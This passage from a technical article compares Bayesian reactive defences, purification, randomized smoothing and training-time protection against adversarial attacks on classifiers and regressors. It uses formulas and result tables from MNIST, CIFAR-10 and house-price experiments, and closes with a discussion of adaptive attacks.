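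The amount of noise can matter a great deal. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that, in tests on web-shop pages that AI agents read, raising a fixed noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under attack from 33 to 75 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by only one percentage point.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, express purification as a search for the most probable original:

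$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \big[\log p(x' \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x)\big]$$

With *λ* = 1, this is the peak of the distribution of originals over which the reactive defence would average. Both approaches use a channel and a model of clean data. In the simplest version of the formula, the channel is Gaussian noise, and one variant of TARO learns the channel from generated attacks. The basic algorithm omits the channel and moves the received image step by step towards images that are likely under the diffusion model.

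Keeping only the most probable original input can produce abrupt changes in the classifier's output. In the two-word spam filter, suppose that 40 percent of senders whose email contains only the spam word add the good word, whether or not they are spammers. An email that arrives with both words then has a 51 percent chance of having had both from the start, so the purifier leaves it unchanged and the filter gives it a 31 percent probability of being spam. If the share of senders who add the good word rises to 50 percent, the most probable original is the email with the spam word alone, and the spam probability jumps to 90 percent. Averaging over both possible originals gives 60 percent in the first case and 63 percent in the second.

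Many purifiers are random, so repeated runs give slightly different restored inputs. Wesego and Rooshenas use 20 runs per image in their main tests. Repeated runs make purification look more like the reactive defence, but their spread comes from noise that the purifier adds and is not guaranteed to match the probabilities of the possible original inputs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) instead fixes the random seed, so the same input always gives the same restored input.

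*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth the alteration away and rarely restore the original image.

### Randomized smoothing as a special case

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier *f* into a new one that returns the most common answer over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x') = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x' + \delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

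Randomized smoothing is attractive because it provides a guarantee. For a given input, the defender can calculate a size such that, with high probability, no smaller alteration changes the classifier's answer.

Arce and colleagues derive the method from their reactive defence by making three simplifications: a single estimate $\hat\theta$ of the parameters, a channel of Gaussian noise, and a flat prior, under which every possible original is equally probable. With a single parameter estimate, only the average over originals remains:

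$$p(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)\, p(x \mid x')\, dx$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid x')$ is proportional to $p(x' \mid x)\,p(x)$. The flat prior makes $p(x)$ a constant, which leaves the Gaussian density $\mathcal N(x'; x, \sigma^2 I)$. That density depends only on the distance between *x* and *x′*, so swapping the two changes nothing:

$$p(x \mid x') = \mathcal N(x; x', \sigma^2 I)$$

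The possible originals are therefore noisy copies of the input that arrived, and the prediction is the classifier's average answer over them:

$$p(y \mid x') = \mathbb E_{\delta}\big[p(y \mid x' + \delta, \hat\theta)\big]$$

The Bayesian method averages the classifier's probabilities over copies of the input, while randomized smoothing counts the class predicted for each copy as one vote. The two give the same result if the classifier puts all its probability on one class for each copy.

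The flat prior is the harmful simplification, because it makes a random pattern of pixels as plausible an original as a handwritten digit. The uniform guess in AB-ACRA's malware tests made a similar assumption about files and did no better than no protection. However, smoothing provides a guarantee without any model of clean data or the attacker, while averaging over originals does not provide a guarantee in general.

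### Protection in training

Arce and colleagues also use the channel to change what the classifier learns. For each training example, they average the probability of the correct label over altered versions of the input, and then apply Bayes' rule to the parameters:

$$p_R(\theta \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i} \mathbb E_{x'_i \mid x_i, \theta}\big[p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\big]$$

Protection in training lowers the probability of parameter sets that mislabel altered examples. When a new item arrives, the classifier averages $p(y \mid x', \theta)$ over the resulting posterior without trying to infer the original item. The model treats the label as if it depended on the altered input. For spam this reverses the actual order, since the email was spam before anyone altered it, but it makes classification much faster.

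Adversarial training, the usual way to protect a classifier during training, is also a special case of the Bayesian approach. The Bayesian approach reduces to it if the channel always applies the most damaging alteration within a size limit, the prior on the parameters is flat, and training returns a single best estimate.

To prove that protecting the inference and protecting training give different predictions, Arce and colleagues use a simple regression in which *y* equals *θx* plus noise. Suppose clean values of *x* have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attack adds noise with variance 0.25. Part of a large received value is then probably due to the attack, so the reactive defence shrinks it:

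$$\mathbb E[x \mid x'] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25}\,x' = 0.8\,x', \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x \mid x') = 0.2$$

The table shows each method applied to a received value of 1.5. In this example, there are enough training data to estimate the slope *θ* of clean data precisely as 2, and the noise in *y* has variance 0.1.

| Method | Treats the original as | Predicted mean of *y* | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
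| No protection | exactly 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Purification | exactly 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 1.5, with variance 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Reactive defence | 1.2, with variance 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Protection in training | exactly 1.5, but with a slope of 1.68 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

If the attack works as assumed, the reactive defence gives the correct distribution. Purification gives the correct mean, but its 95 percent interval is much too narrow, at ±0.6 instead of ±1.9. Smoothing accounts for the noise but doesn't shrink the value. A model protected in training learns a flatter line, which brings its mean close to the correct one, but its uncertainty is no greater than the unprotected model's.

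More data would not remove this difference. Unlike the variance after protected training, the reactive variance contains a term for the uncertainty about the original that stays the same for every *x′*. The two variances can be equal for all inputs only if the defender can recover the original perfectly.

### Handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which they ran for 50 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The total change to an image was limited to a Euclidean distance of 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is a change of this size.

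| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 81% |
| Reactive, offline | 87% | 77% |

The unprotected network was also Bayesian, so averaging over parameters gave almost no protection by itself. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce and colleagues had already designed attacks that can steer a Bayesian model's entire predictive distribution.

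The online defence loses seven points of accuracy on unaltered images. With these figures, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the unprotected network if more than about one image in 12 is attacked.

The reactive defences' apparent clear lead over protection in training largely disappears in the supplement to the 2026 revision. The best training-time variant in the main comparison reached 70 percent under the same attack. In the supplement, Arce and colleagues varied how many altered versions of each image they sampled when training with MIX. With one version, accuracy under a PGD attack of size 2 was 67 percent, with a standard deviation of 27 points. With 50 versions, it was 83 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and accuracy on unaltered images was 99 percent.

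Training-time protection is also much faster during operation. The online defence took 2,470 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.6 for ordinary classification, even though it used only five parameter sets and 100 training images as candidates. With only about ten candidates per digit, the closest one may look quite unlike the incoming image.

Some of this time looks avoidable. If the channel is a one-step attack plus noise, the attacked version of each candidate depends on the candidate and the parameters but not on the incoming image. The defender could compute these versions once, store them, and compare each new image with them. That would leave time for many more candidates.

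For larger images, the evidence covers only protection in training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, a network trained with MIX correctly classified 79 percent of images under a PGD attack of size 2, compared with 73 percent for adversarial training and 44 percent for the unprotected network. Arce and colleagues ran each of these tests only twice.

### House prices

The reactive defences do less well in the regression tests. On the California Housing data, Arce and colleagues measured typical error size (root mean squared error) and negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives high probability to the true value and rises steeply when the model predicts a wrong value with low uncertainty. PGD+ is a version of PGD that alternates between attacking the prediction and its uncertainty.

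| Defence | Error, unaltered | Error, PGD | Error, PGD+ | Neg. log-likelihood, unaltered | Neg. log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.15 | 1.96 |
| Reactive, online | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.11 | 2.34 |
| Reactive, offline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 9.73 | 10.20 |
| Training with MIX | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| Training with a learned channel | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

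The reactive defences have almost the same error with or without an attack, but that error is about as large as the unprotected model's error under PGD. They help only against PGD+, and they more than double the error on unaltered data. Stability alone does not make a defence good, since a model that ignored its input would be perfectly stable. Training with a learned channel gives about the same error as the reactive defences under both attacks and a lower error on unaltered data.

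Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual errors, is poor. If the offline predictions were bell curves of equal width, a negative log-likelihood of 9.73 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.09, or a fifth of the typical error. The online defence is less overconfident, which is some evidence that reweighting the parameters is worthwhile. Arce and colleagues found the same general pattern on their other regression data.

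They attribute the weaknesses of the reactive defences to oversmoothing, in which averaging over many candidates blurs input differences that matter for the prediction. This would explain the large errors on unaltered data. The overconfidence may also arise because one or two candidates receive nearly all the weight. The prediction is then as narrow as theirs, even when no candidate is close to the true original.

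### Attacks on the plain network and on the defence

Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model, but they do not specify in the paper or its supplement whether they attacked the plain network or the network together with its reactive defence.

The difference could be large because, in the version with training images as candidates, the network never processes the image that arrives. It classifies the candidates, and the received image only determines their weights. An attack on the plain network changes pixels so that the network misclassifies the image, but these changes may hardly affect which candidates are closest. An attack on the defence would instead move the image towards candidates that show another digit. If the tests used only attacks on the plain network, the 81 percent applies to an attacker who is unaware of the defence, whereas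 a white-box attack on a network with protected training always targets the actual defence.

Researchers have repeatedly run into this problem with purification. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that testing with attacks that ignore the purifier can greatly overstate its robustness. In their CIFAR-10 results, measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. The first attack in the table replaces the purifier's gradient with a rough approximation, the second follows gradients through the purifier more closely, and the third follows them through the whole procedure. The fourth makes smooth changes that resemble natural variation in images, and does not follow the size limit used for the others.

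| Attack | DiffPure | TARO, basic | TARO, learned channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradient | 81.4% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| Gradient through the purifier | 51.3% | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| Gradient through the full procedure | not tested | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| Smooth changes | 0.0% | not tested | 90.1% |

DiffPure looks strong against the first attack but fails completely against the last. TARO with a learned channel remains robust in every test, which supports the idea of modelling the alteration explicitly. The evidence is limited, because the third test used 128 images and the fourth only 64. Wesego and Rooshenas also trained the channel on attacks they generated themselves, so it may do worse against other kinds of alteration.

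Simpler defences can do worse. In the web-shop tests of *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40 percent against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 8 percent against those who did.

Researchers sometimes skip such tests because they take so much computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one purifier out of its tests against informed attackers for this reason. Computation would be a smaller obstacle for the reactive digit classifier, which takes 2.5 seconds per image. A 50-step attack on the full defence would take about two minutes, plus the time to compute the gradients.
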